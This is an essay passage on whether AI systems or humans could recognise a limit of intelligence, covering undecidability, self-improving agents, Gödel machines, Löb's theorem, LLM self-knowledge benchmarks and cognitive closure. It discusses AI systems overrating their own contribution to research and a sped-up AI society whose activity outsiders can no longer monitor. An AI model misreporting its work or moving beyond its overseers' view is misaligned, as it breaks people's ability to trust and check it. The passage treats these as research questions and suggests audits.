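Fox seems right that Rice's theorem does not settle the question. But whether speed is part of intelligence depends on the definition, and someone could reasonably call the slow ChatGPT intelligent but impractical. Fox also does not claim to have shown that intelligence is decidable. He notes that a trait can depend on how a machine is built and still be undecidable, such as both having a given number of states and stopping on every input. He considers the question open until someone defines intelligence formally.

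Whether a program is superintelligent is much easier to check when the definition is a finite test. If superintelligence meant answering at least 95 of 100 particular questions correctly within an hour, an assessor with the right answers could run the program for an hour and mark the results. Checking is harder when the definition covers infinitely many possible questions, because nobody can test the program on all of them.

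### No general method, or no proof for this machine?

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate their argument with the Busy Beaver. They point out that no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it is a busy beaver, and that about 40 five-state machines were still unsettled in 2016. The first point still holds, but the 2024 proof settled all of those machines. The volunteers did this without a method that works for every machine, by using many partial methods and writing separate proofs where these failed.

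Only an infinite collection of questions can be undecidable. For any single machine, the correct answer is either yes or no, so one of two trivial programs, "print yes" and "print no", gives it, though the difficulty is knowing which. Fox similarly argues that Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that judges every case, but not a judgement about a particular case. A laboratory could also build only designs that come with a proof. Alfonseca and colleagues object that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, which would exclude the general systems that people want. Better methods of proof could weaken this practical objection.

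Incompleteness can affect a single machine. If ZF is consistent, it can't prove that O'Rear's 748-state machine runs forever, though mathematicians who accept a stronger formal system can settle the question. Showing that a particular claim of optimality has no proof would require a similar result for that claim, and nobody has produced one about the limit of any real AI system.

The fifth system might therefore be able to prove something about systems of its kind, and the general theorems would not prevent anyone from checking the proof. (A proof that its own reasoning is reliable would raise further problems.) But such a proof would have to account for programs that contain the answers. Suppose the system claims that no program that fits on the laboratory's computer can score above 94 per cent on the test. There are finitely many such programs, just as there are finitely many five-state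 machines, but the claim is false. If the test has 100 questions with four options each, the answer key fits into 25 bytes, and a program that contains it will score 100 per cent.

The claim would have to exclude programs that already contain the answers. It might cover only neural networks trained by a stated method on stated data, and use questions chosen at random afterwards. Checking every possible network is infeasible, because even a tiny one with a million 16-bit settings has 2^16,000,000 versions. The five-state Turing machines numbered about 2^44 before any reductions. A proof would need to cover nearly all the networks with a few arguments, as the multipliers in the paint problem cover infinitely many plans.

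It would also need a mathematical description of where the questions come from. Shannon could prove his limit because he had an exact description of the noise, and Schaeffer's team had the rules of checkers. The laboratory has no comparable description of the problems it wants its systems to solve, so it cannot yet state the theorem that the fifth system would have to prove.

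## What a system can learn by testing itself

Without a proof, the main evidence for the fifth system's claim would be its own failed attempts to improve itself. Suppose that over a month it devised 300 changes to its code and training and tested each one, and none raised its score.

Some systems already work this way. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a programming system that edits its own code and scores each new version on a benchmark. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how the system keeps a growing archive of versions to build on.

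### What 300 failures show

If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 4.9 per cent when p is 1 per cent, and lower when p is higher. The fifth system's success rate is therefore below about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of failures, so 3,000 failures with no successes would lower it to 0.1 per cent.

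A system can find many improvements even if few of its attempts succeed. If one change in 1,000 worked, the system would have a 74 per cent chance of failing 300 times in a row, but it could expect about ten successes in 10,000 attempts.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and the test is reliable. If the 300 changes were really 30 ideas, each tried in ten nearly identical versions, the upper limit on the success rate per idea would be about 10 per cent. Even if the attempts were independent, a test that missed half of all real improvements would double the limit from 1 to 2 per cent, and a saturated test might miss nearly all of them.

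Luck can also produce false successes. If each of 300 useless changes has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to help, about 15 will. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) warns that when an agent can keep enlarging the set of changes it chooses from, a gain on test data is not enough to show real improvement unless that set stays small relative to the amount of data.

Even with a perfect test, the 1 per cent figure applies only to changes of the kind that the fifth system generates.

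### Local optima and shared blind spots

Suppose the fifth system's design has 1,000 on-off settings. Changing any one of them lowers the score, but changing a particular five together would raise it from 94 to 97. A system that tests one change at a time will find no improvement, because it has reached a local optimum, which is a design that scores higher than every design one change away but isn't the best. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five settings out of 1,000, so random guessing would almost never find the right five, but an engineer who understood how they interact might try them early.

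Early self-improving programs got stuck in a similar way. In the 1970s, Douglas Lenat's program AM built new mathematical concepts out of old ones, and its successor, Eurisko, could also revise its own rules for searching. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, recounts that both programs made promising progress at first but then stalled, and that many researchers came to regard unlimited self-improvement as a fallacy. One argument for their view is that every learning system has to favour some kinds of answer over others. A stronger bias makes learning faster, but it also makes the system more likely to get stuck at a local optimum.

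Hall replies that evolution also searches by building on what it already has, so by the same reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life. He infers that some technique keeps narrowing evolution's search as organisms become more complex, and that programmers might be able to copy it. Nobody has shown that they can. AM's failure was not evidence of a limit in mathematics, however, because people went on making mathematical discoveries.

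An archive helps with local optima because it lets a system return to versions that score below the current best. A version with two of the five changes would score worse than the original, but it might still lead to the version with all five. The Huxley-Gödel Machine goes further and chooses which versions to build on by how well their descendants perform.

An archive helps less with a blind spot that all the versions share. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes that the Darwin Gödel Machine, as its developers reported it, relies on language models that stay fixed throughout. If those models lack some concept, hundreds of versions may all fail to propose a change that depends on it. New information from outside or proposals from a differently trained model could fill the gap.

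Successful runs are also hard to interpret. According to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), papers on these systems report the gains at the end of a run, which do not show whether a particular edit was aimed at the failure that prompted it. If most edits are closer to guesses than to repairs, we can learn little from 300 failed edits about whether a repairable fault remains.

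### A search that always gives an answer

A perfect search procedure would always stop and either name a real improvement or correctly report that none was available. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no program can do this for every possible source of proposals.

In their proof, a program scores 1 if it stops and prints 1, and 0 otherwise. The current program scores 0. For any search procedure, they construct a list with one new candidate, followed by endless copies of the current program. The candidate runs the search procedure on that same list. If the search selects the candidate, the candidate prints 0, so the search has chosen a program no better than the current one. If the search does not select the candidate, the candidate prints 1, so the search has missed the only improvement on the list.

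The theorem concerns the worst case, and such a candidate may never turn up in practice. A search with a fixed number of proposals and a time limit for each avoids the problem, because a candidate that tried to run the whole search inside itself would run out of time. The search's report of "no improvement found" is reliable, but it means only that none of these proposals raised the score within the time limit.

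That score can mislead even when nothing is trying to exploit it. Moser and colleagues describe a program that solves all ten of its tasks, but too slowly to count, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes it solve one task quickly enough to count but leaves it unable to solve another. After five updates, the measured score has risen to 5, while the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. Conversely, if a change lets the fifth system solve a problem in two hours that it could not solve before, a test with a one-hour limit will record no progress. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger time budget.

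### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposes a theoretical system that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It works as follows.

1. The designers give the machine an initial program for dealing with its environment and a utility function, which measures the total reward that it can expect over the rest of its life.
2. They add axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, the cost of each computation and whatever they know about the environment.
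3. A part of the code called the proof searcher generates replacement programs and looks for a proof that, at some time t, utility if the machine switches to the replacement > utility if it does not switch and keeps searching.
4. If it finds such a proof before time t, the machine runs the replacement, which may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Suppose the current program has an expected utility of 100 and a replacement offers 110, but the proof searcher might be about to find another replacement worth 150. If waiting for the second one has an expected utility of 140, after subtracting what is lost by waiting, the required inequality is false for the first. As long as its axioms are true, the machine will not prove the inequality, so it will keep searching.

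Schmidhuber's optimality theorem generalises this example. If the axioms are consistent, any switch the machine makes has a higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative. This is because the option of not switching includes every replacement the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber calls such a switch globally optimal, but he means relative to the machine's resources and its initial way of searching for proofs, so the new program need not be the best possible one.

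If the machine runs for years without changing itself, its program may be the best available, but there are several other possible explanations.

The proof may exist but take too long to find. The searcher gives each method of generating proofs a share of its time roughly equal to the probability its designers assigned to that method. If a method with a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰ needed only 1,000 steps to produce the proof, the machine would take more than 30,000 years to finish them at a billion steps a second.

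Some improvements may also have no proof. Schmidhuber acknowledges that even with unlimited computation, the machine must ignore improvements that its axioms are too weak to prove. Using their simple score, Moser and colleagues show that any fixed system that demands proof misses infinitely many real improvements. The system must prove that the current program will never print 1 in order to prove that a replacement is better. But the current program may run forever without any proof that it does, as may be the case with Antihydra.

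A third possibility, described by Yampolskiy, is that a system never makes a change because making it later is always just as good as making it now. Schmidhuber's inequality would then be false at every moment. Schmidhuber also gives a version with ≥ in place of >, which would let the machine make the change, though it would also accept changes that gain nothing.

The machine would come closest to reporting a limit if it proved that it should delete its own proof searcher. Such a proof would mean further searching was not worth the resources it would use. But a machine with only an hour left to run might prove this even if enormous improvements were possible, because it would have no time to find and use them.

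Yampolskiy argues that no program can improve itself in this deeper sense. If a program cannot solve a problem, it cannot rewrite itself into a program that can, because the rewriting would count as part of the original program's solution. The argument works only if "can solve" covers everything the program might do after any amount of rewriting. If each attempt is limited to an hour, a program might fail today, rewrite itself overnight and succeed tomorrow. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* makes a compatible distinction between proving that a change increases utility and proving that an agent can now solve problems outside the class its resources allow.

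### What a system cannot prove about its own reasoning

Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent. If they are, the machine cannot prove that from the axioms themselves, because no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which the last section used to show that set theory cannot settle S(748).

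In 1955, Martin Löb proved a more general result. Suppose a formal system F wants a guarantee for its proofs of some statement P, in the form "if F proves P, then P is true". Löb's theorem says that F can prove this guarantee only if it can prove P itself. The result follows from Gödel's:

1. Suppose F proves "if F proves P, then P is true".
2. Add the axiom "P is false" to F, and call the larger system F⁺.
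3. F⁺ can prove that F does not prove P, since otherwise P would be true.
4. If F does not prove P, then adding "P is false" to F creates no contradiction. F⁺ can follow this reasoning too, so it proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's second theorem, F⁺ must be inconsistent.
6. Assuming that P is false therefore leads to a contradiction in F, so F proves P.

A system F is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness therefore requires, for each statement P, a guarantee that if F proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, F cannot prove all of these guarantees if it is consistent. When P is "0 = 1", for example, the guarantee amounts to saying that F is consistent.

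Yampolskiy counts this as an obstacle to self-improvement, since a system would need to verify that its modified versions still reason correctly. Suppose the fifth system designs a sixth that uses the same axioms and acts on whatever it proves. A general guarantee for the sixth system's proofs would also cover the fifth's own, so Löb's theorem rules it out. The fifth system could give the guarantee for a successor with weaker axioms, much as set theory can prove that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. But each successor in such a line would have weaker axioms than the one before, rather like the descending ranks in Alexander's theorem.

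A system can still prove ordinary theorems, including optimality certificates like the multipliers in the paint problem, without proving anything about its own soundness. It can prove conditional statements about itself, such as "if my axioms are consistent, they cannot prove their own consistency". It can also, in principle, prove that no contradiction has a proof shorter than a million symbols, by checking every proof below that length.

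Gödel's and Löb's theorems would therefore not by themselves prevent the fifth system from proving that nothing better of its kind exists. They would prevent it from also proving that its proofs are always right, but such a proof would be of no use to the laboratory, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency.

### Can a finite system derive its own limits?

In *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, Buono (2026) makes the much stronger claim that no finite system of rules can derive a particular theorem about its own limits if the system is consistent and expressive enough to describe itself. He applies this to AI and concludes that when a model states one of its fundamental limits, the statement must originally have come from people. If he were right, the fifth system could not discover its own limit.

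Ordinary arithmetic is a good test case, because Buono accepts that it is expressive enough. Its axioms can prove that, if they are consistent, they cannot prove their own consistency. The system can therefore derive a theorem about its own limits. If Buono means only that the system can't prove this limit unconditionally, then the defensible part of his result is close to what Gödel proved in 1931, and it gives no reason to think that a system can't discover other limits.

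The proof that Buono gives for all finite systems has a more basic problem. He argues that a system would have to contain a representation of itself, which would contain a further representation, and so on forever, so the system could not be finite. But a description of a system's code doesn't need to contain endless copies. The following instruction produces an exact copy of itself:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

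Programmers write programs that print their own code in much the same way. Schmidhuber relies on this when he includes a description of the Gödel machine's software in that software, and Buono's own construction of a self-referring statement uses a similar technique. (Yampolskiy worries that a system needs all of its memory to model itself, leaving none to record the result. That could stop it from simulating itself in full, but not from proving things about its code.)

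Two other steps in the paper fail. Buono says that a computer can decide whether a system derives a given statement, because it can list all the derivations. The list will eventually include a derivation of the statement if one exists, but if there is none, the computer may search forever. Buono also treats a system that denies a truth about itself as inconsistent. But a consistent system can prove something false, as long as it does not also prove the opposite. For example, if arithmetic is consistent, it remains consistent after we add the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent".

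A theorem about what a system can derive, even if correct, would not rule out learning by experiment. A model that gets 40 long multiplications wrong and receives the marks has evidence of a limit, even if no one has told it about one.

### When a whole society speeds up

A society of AI systems could also misjudge its own progress because its clocks speed up along with its thinking. Hutter imagines a virtual world whose inhabitants are programs. If engineers run the entire simulation faster, the inhabitants' thoughts and surroundings speed up by the same factor, so they notice no change. If they can see the real world outside, it appears to slow down.

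Hutter quotes an argument in which computing speed doubles after every two years of work. Once AI systems do the work, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, so an endless future for the AI systems would take four years for everyone else. Hutter expects physics to prevent the speed-up from becoming infinite, but it could still be enormous.

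Suppose the inhabitants take the laboratory's test once in each of their own years, with a time limit measured by their own clocks. If nothing changes except the speed of their world, they might score 94 every time and report a plateau. An outsider who counted correct answers per calendar day would see explosive growth. Both would be right, because the inhabitants would be producing many more answers per day but not better ones.

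Changes in relative speed can affect the quality of decisions. If the inhabitants speed up but their surroundings do not, they can think for longer about each observation. Hutter expects this to improve their decisions, perhaps up to a limit set by the amount of information they receive. If only the surroundings speed up, the inhabitants get more information before each decision but have less time to think about each piece of it. Using the extra computation to add inhabitants of the same kind would not make any individual more intelligent, but it might make their society as a whole more intelligent.

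Outsiders would instead struggle to keep up. At first they could record events and replay them in slow motion. But a world running 1,000 times faster than theirs would produce 1,000 years of history every year, so viewers who watched all of it slowed to their own pace would fall 999 years further behind each year. Eventually their recorders would be too slow as well, and they could monitor only rough statistics. Hutter adds that an efficient society would compress its information, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise.

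The growing delay comes entirely from speed, and better recorders would help. To read compressed data, outsiders would need to know the encoding. The inhabitants' intelligence matters only if they have ideas that people could not follow at any speed. Hutter thinks that if intelligence has an upper limit and humans are already close to it, which he doubts, outsiders could understand the recordings. If all they receive is noise, they cannot tell whether the inhabitants are still becoming more intelligent or stopped long ago.

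### Do language models know what they can do?

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 14,381 items covering 15 abilities. Two of the tests measure how accurately a model reports what it can do. In one, the model answers a difficult question and then answers yes or no to whether it knows how to solve the problem. It scores a point for a yes after a right answer or a no after a wrong one. In the other, the model gives its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 per cent. The researchers sort the answers into ten bands by confidence and compare each band's average confidence with its share of right answers.

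Overall scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest. Li and colleagues also gave 153 of the questions to 36 people.

| Group | Overall score on the shorter test |
|---|---|
| Best language model | 66.8 |
| Engineers | 66.7 |
| PhD students | 65.8 |
| High-school students | 62.7 |
| Median language model | 57.9 |

The overall scores also cover abilities such as understanding social customs. Most models scored well below people in metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and self-awareness, the two categories that contain the tests described above. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

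A high score on these two tests does not require much self-knowledge. Suppose the fifth system gets 94 out of 100 questions right and says after every one that it knew how to solve it. It scores 94 on the yes-or-no test without spotting any of its six errors. If it also reports 94 per cent confidence every time, its confidence matches its accuracy perfectly. To learn where it could improve, it would have to tell its failures from its successes.

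Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) measured this more directly in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* Most of the models they tested predicted better than chance which tasks they would pass, but all overestimated their overall success. Newer and larger models were generally no better at distinguishing tasks they would pass from tasks they would fail, except among Anthropic's Claude models. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks. After failing, some models lowered their estimates and made much better decisions, while others did not.

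More recent results also show overconfidence. In an experiment from *Blind Spots* (2026), models read a computing task and, before starting it, estimated their chance of completing it. The table shows how far their average estimate exceeded their success rate.

| Model | Easier benchmark (percentage points) | Harder benchmark (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 22 | 24 |
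| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 | 41 |

All the models estimated lower success rates on the harder benchmark, but their actual success rates fell by more. If the same pattern holds at the edge of a system's abilities, its judgements will be least reliable on the tasks that matter most for deciding whether it has reached a ceiling.

A model might predict its own failures without inspecting itself, simply by having learned which problems most models find hard. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) cites work by Song, Hu and Mahowald showing that language models may not accurately report their own knowledge of language. One check is to have a second model predict the first one's results from the same public information. If the second model did equally well, the first would have shown no special access to its own abilities.

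None of these experiments involves asking a model how much better another system could be. The invented laboratory could ask its second system, which scored 84 per cent, for the highest score that any later system of its kind could reach. If the second system answered 85 per cent, the third system's score of 93 per cent would be a good reason to distrust the fifth system's answer to the same question.

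### When a system rates its own progress

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a post from June 2026, argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so outsiders need evidence from inside the companies. If a company's own models produce that evidence, they are measuring themselves again. Suppose the invented laboratory asks the fifth system to judge from the laboratory's research records whether people or the system led each piece of work. It reports that it led less than 1 per cent of the work in the first month and 30 per cent six months later.

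Such ratings can be wrong in both directions. The fifth system might recognise 90 per cent of the work that it led, but wrongly claim 10 per cent of the work that people led. If its true share in the later month were 25 per cent, it would report 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 75 = 30 per cent.

The first month's figure helps to check this. If the system rated both months in the same way, it is very unlikely to have claimed credit for 10 per cent of people's work, because it would then have reported at least about 10 per cent for the first month. A constant tendency to overrate its own contribution therefore could not explain most of the rise. A change in how it made the ratings could explain it, as could a change in how staff record their work that made the system's part look larger.

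Google DeepMind's framework *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends that independent third parties audit both the tasks and the results when developers test AI systems. At the invented laboratory, auditors could rate a random sample of the work without seeing the system's ratings.

Even accurate ratings would not show how close the fifth system is to a limit of intelligence. If AI systems led all the work, their share would stay at 100 per cent however much better later systems became. The share could also level off at 60 per cent because managers wanted to keep the remaining decisions for people.

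## Whether people could recognise the limit of human thought

After thousands of years of inquiry, people still cannot answer some questions. The usual example is how a brain produces conscious experience. Several philosophers have concluded that some truths are permanently beyond us, which would mean that human thought has a limit. Even if they are right, people might reach that limit without recognising it.

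### The argument for cognitive closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn coined the term "cognitive closure". *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) quotes his definition, which says roughly that a type of mind is closed to a property of the world if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property. A dog, for example, is closed to the properties of electrons. The argument that humans are in a similar position has three steps:

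1. Other species cannot grasp some truths, and seem unable even to conceive of what they are missing.
2. The human mind is an evolved organ too, and it evolved to deal with problems of survival and reproduction.
3. Some truths are therefore probably beyond human minds as well.

The philosopher of mind Jerry Fodor gave a version of this argument that doesn't depend on evolution. He reasoned that anything with beliefs must have some built-in structure, since a brick has none and believes nothing. That structure restricts which beliefs a mind can have, so there must be thoughts it cannot think. If this is right, it applies to every finite mind, including any machine.

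The linguist Noam Chomsky compares our ability to form theories with our ability to learn languages. He thinks children are born with a grammar that lets them learn human languages quickly, but would not let them learn every possible language. Similarly, he thinks an inborn "science-forming faculty" lets us reach some theories but not others. He calls unsolved questions that we could answer "problems", and those that we never could "mysteries". Heredity, for example, was a problem before scientists discovered DNA's structure. Neither Chomsky nor Fodor claims to know which of today's open questions are mysteries.

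McGinn names some problems that he thinks people cannot solve, including consciousness, free will and the self. He thinks that people understand things by breaking them into simple elements and finding the laws that combine them. This works in physics and geometry, but he argues that conscious states cannot be built up from parts of the brain. He thinks the answer would involve nothing supernatural, and that a mind with a different structure might find it.

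Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, accepts that our minds restrict how we can think, but denies that there must therefore be truths we cannot grasp, which is what cognitive closure means. He imagines one creature that locates points in space with pairs of coordinates, and another that divides space into frames within frames. Each may be unable to think in the other's way, but both can pick out any point as precisely as they like. He concludes that closure is possible but does not follow from the restrictions. The comparison with animals still makes closure fairly likely, because a dog has no alternative way of representing electrons, but we can't tell from it where closure begins.

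### Four conditions

When people say that something is beyond human thought, they may mean any of four things.

- **Not knowing the answer.** Nobody knows whether Antihydra, the six-state machine that leads to an unsolved problem about odd and even numbers, ever stops.
- **Being unable to find it.** Human Go players might never have discovered some of the ideas that they learned from computer programs, although they could use them once they had seen them.
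- **Being unable to understand it when told.** A child of three is temporarily in this position with long division.
- **Being unable to frame the question.** A dog isn't puzzled by electrons.

The comparison with animals mostly concerns questions that animals cannot formulate, whereas people have been asking the questions in McGinn's examples for centuries. Vlerick and Boudry add that only a limit in the thinker counts as cognitive closure. The edge of the visible universe doesn't count, for example, because greater intelligence would not let anyone see past it.

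### Questions that nobody can frame

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel considers people with a permanent mental age of nine, who cannot understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. He imagines a species in which this is normal, living in a world without anyone more capable. There would still be truths that its members could not conceive of, even though nobody could tell them so.

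Nagel then imagines higher beings who stand to us as we stand to the permanent nine-year-olds. They could correctly say that there are things we cannot understand. If these beings did not exist but the world were otherwise the same, we would still be unable to understand those things. Our inability to give an example of an inconceivable truth is therefore no evidence that there are none. Nagel also supposes that one of the nine-year-olds becomes a philosopher and wonders whether some things are beyond him. He would be right to wonder, although he could never say what those things were.

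The thought experiment shows that a mind could have such a limit and suspect it, but it does not show that human minds have one. Nagel's better-known example, that we cannot know what it is like to be a bat, concerns a limit set by our experience rather than our intelligence. A being far more intelligent than us might not know either, because it would also lack a bat's experience.

In an essay on what we can discern about things we cannot conceive, Wolpert (2022) compares humans with a paramecium, a single-celled organism that cannot conceive of a question, let alone ask one. He wonders whether there are ideas as far beyond us as questions are beyond a paramecium. Language and mathematics have extended our thinking enormously, but he suspects that both are severely limited. All human mathematics ultimately depends on human language, and another kind of mind might use something that we would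 not recognise as either.

We cannot use human thought to settle Wolpert's question of whether some ideas are inconceivable to us. We would have to conceive of such an idea to give an example of one, and we would have to check every possible idea, including any we cannot conceive of, to show that there are none.

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett objects to using animals as evidence that consciousness is a mystery. He argues that monkeys are not baffled by electrons because they cannot understand the questions, whereas we understand questions about consciousness and free will well enough to be baffled by them. He also uses Chomsky's own work on language to argue against Chomsky. If people can understand an endless variety of sentences, and somebody could write the answer to such a question as a book of ordinary sentences, it is hard to see what would stop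 us from understanding the book. Dennett accepts that humanity will never know some things, but he expects us to run out of time before we reach the limit of what we can understand.

This is a good reply to McGinn's use of the comparison, though understanding a question doesn't guarantee that we can find or understand the answer. A ten-year-old can understand what it would mean for Antihydra to stop. A reader can follow the grammar of every sentence in a physics textbook and still not understand the physics. Dennett's reply does not apply to questions we cannot frame, because we would not be baffled by those either.

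A question can also seem deep because people have framed it badly. Vlerick and Boudry suggest that asking how mind emerges from matter may be like asking how an eternal soul enters a mortal body, a question that has no scientific answer because it rests on a false assumption.

### Tools and other people

McGinn compared our mental abilities to our physical ones, noting that people walk easily, swim with practice and should not attempt to fly. Vlerick replies that people do fly, in aeroplanes. He argues that judging the reach of human thought by what an unaided brain can do is as misleading as judging human movement by what an unaided body can do.

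In two of his simpler examples, a colour-blind man learns which objects are red by asking his wife, and a chemist detects acid with litmus paper. Neither can sense the property directly, but both can detect it. Writing extends memory, and mathematics lets people reason about things they otherwise couldn't. Kant argued that people could only conceive of space and time as independent and absolute. In Einstein's theory they are neither, so Kant might have considered relativity a permanent mystery.

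Other people extend our thinking too. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) point out that probably no single scientist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, but the scientific community does. They argue that tools and collaborators can be combined in endless ways, so anyone who calls a question a mystery should have to show that no possible combination would help.

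Nobody could meet that demand, because we cannot list tools that nobody has invented. But optimists would face the same problem if they had to show that some combination will always help. The reply undermines claims that particular questions are beyond us, but it does not show that we can answer all of them.

Vlerick and Boudry also distinguish having a true theory from finding it intuitive. Mathematicians can prove that a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, has 16 corners, 32 edges and 24 square faces, but probably none of them can picture it as they picture a cube. Physicists make extremely accurate predictions with quantum mechanics, although many cannot make intuitive sense of it. McGinn says his "head spins" when he thinks about mind and brain, but Vlerick and Boudry reply that this shows at most that the correct theory would feel strange. A theory can also be false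 even though people find it easy to understand, as they did the theory that the sun goes round the Earth.

This distinction matters if our tools become much more capable than we are. A computer model of the climate calculates far more than any scientist could, but scientists understand the equations behind it. Suppose instead that a machine predicted the weather perfectly using principles that no person could learn. We could use the predictions, so human knowledge would have advanced in one sense, but human thought might have reached its limit.

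Boudry and colleagues think that as science approached the limit of human thought, it would more likely slow down gradually, with each discovery taking more effort, than stop suddenly. This would make the limit especially hard to recognise, because harder problems or less funding could produce the same slowdown.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch denies that any explanation is permanently beyond us. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any other being can. His reasoning is roughly as follows:

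1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process, including the thinking of any brain, if it has enough time and memory.
2. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any computation, given enough of both.
3. If a superior mind differs from ours only in speed and memory, computers can make up the difference.
4. If there were some further difference that no computer could make up, part of the world would be inexplicable to us, and Deutsch regards that claim as equivalent to belief in the supernatural.

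He argues against the astronomer Martin Rees, among others. Scientific American's *Is Science Infinite?* quotes Rees as suggesting that we may be unaware of some concepts crucial to understanding physical reality, much as a monkey is unaware of Darwinism. Rees thinks we might first meet this limit in very complex systems, such as our own brains.

Deutsch's argument is weakest where it infers that whoever can carry out a computation can also understand it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters, without understanding any of them. Philosophers still dispute what this implies about computers, but few think the man himself learns Chinese this way.

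Nagel's imaginary species raises the same difficulty. Its members can follow rules with pencil and paper, so they too can carry out any computation in principle. If that were enough for understanding, they could understand general relativity after all. If it isn't, our own ability to compute doesn't show that we can understand everything. Deutsch treats explaining as a further ability, since a laptop can run any program but doesn't explain anything by itself. So he needs another reason to think our ability to explain has no gaps. The success of science is some evidence, but it covers only questions that people managed to frame.

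Time also limits what a person can follow. Suppose a superior mind's train of thought takes 10¹⁸ elementary steps, about as many as the fastest supercomputers perform in a second. A person who did one step a second would need about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe. A computer could do the work, but the person would still need an explanation of the result that was short enough to follow.

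Notebooks remove only some of the limits of memory, because people can still keep just a few things in mind at once. People get round this by packing complicated ideas into simple ones, as when a mathematician uses a theorem without going back over its proof. This has worked well so far, but nobody has shown that every explanation can be broken into pieces small enough for a person to hold in mind.

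People can also lose interest. No individual could master an explanation that took 300 years to learn, and perhaps nobody would master one that took 30 years and seemed pointless until the end. Deutsch could fairly reply that impatience is not cognitive closure. But a ceiling depends on the resources allowed, so someone with one lifetime may have a ceiling even if someone with endless time, memory and patience does not.

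### Proofs that no method exists

Mathematics has the clearest cases of people recognising a limit from inside. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a general method to decide whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such method exists, building on work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson. Until then, mathematicians could not tell whether the method was impossible or merely hard to find. *Undecidability and unpredictability* (2020) calls such results triumphs of science rather than limitations in its subtitle.

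Individual equations can still be solved, just as the volunteers settled every five-state machine without a general method, so Matiyasevich's theorem is not a reason to stop trying. For decades nobody knew whether three whole-number cubes could add up to 42. In 2019 Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found an answer, three 17-digit numbers, after more than a million hours of computing time.

The theorem also applies to any mind that works by computation, however intelligent. A more intelligent mathematician could not find the general method either, but might solve far more of the individual equations. The proof therefore can't show that human intelligence has reached its limit.

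A similar point applies to limits on what anyone can know about the universe from within it. If someone has to answer yes or no to the question "Will your answer be no?", either answer will be wrong. A bystander might know what the person will answer without being any more intelligent. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) generalises this kind of paradox to prove limits on observation, prediction, memory and control. These limits hold even for agents with more computing power than any ordinary computer could have.

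Gödel tried to derive a limit specifically for human minds. According to *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (Charlesworth, 2019), he conjectured in 1951 that either no computer program can accurately simulate the human mind, or there is a true statement of arithmetic that the mind cannot correctly master. His argument assumes that people reason only by formal rules and never make mistakes. The assumption that they never make mistakes is particularly fragile, because a single contradiction in a formal system would let it prove anything. Charlesworth cites experiments in which a third of the participants misjudged magnitudes by roughly 30,000 per cent.

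Charlesworth claims to have proved, without relying on either assumption, that cognition either is not computational or has a blind spot about itself. But he applies the theorem to groups of people and to any other real-world entity, so it would not show that humans are near the limit of intelligence.

Hossenfelder (2010) points out in *At the Frontier of Knowledge* that proofs about the physical world also depend on their assumptions, and nobody can be certain that a theory's assumptions match reality. For example, the Coleman–Mandula theorem seemed to rule out certain combinations of symmetries in particle physics, but physicists used a loophole in it to develop supersymmetry.

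### What people could recognise

People can usually recognise that they don't know an answer, but it is much harder for them to recognise that they could never find it. Hossenfelder argues that a lack of progress, however long, shows only that progress has not been possible yet. A proof can show that a precisely stated mathematical task is impossible, but the philosophical questions on McGinn's list are far less precise. Even if another mind found the answer and we understood it at once, we still wouldn't know whether we could eventually have found it ourselves.

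To recognise that we cannot understand an answer, we would need someone to give it to us, along with independent reasons to believe it. For instance, its predictions might keep coming true, or a computer might verify its proof. If the best teachers then failed for generations to explain it to anyone, we would have strong but not conclusive evidence of a limit. Vlerick and Boudry quote the philosopher Robert McCauley's observation that the ideas of a moving Earth and deadly microscopic organisms, which people have since got used to, once seemed as contrary to common sense as quantum mechanics does now.

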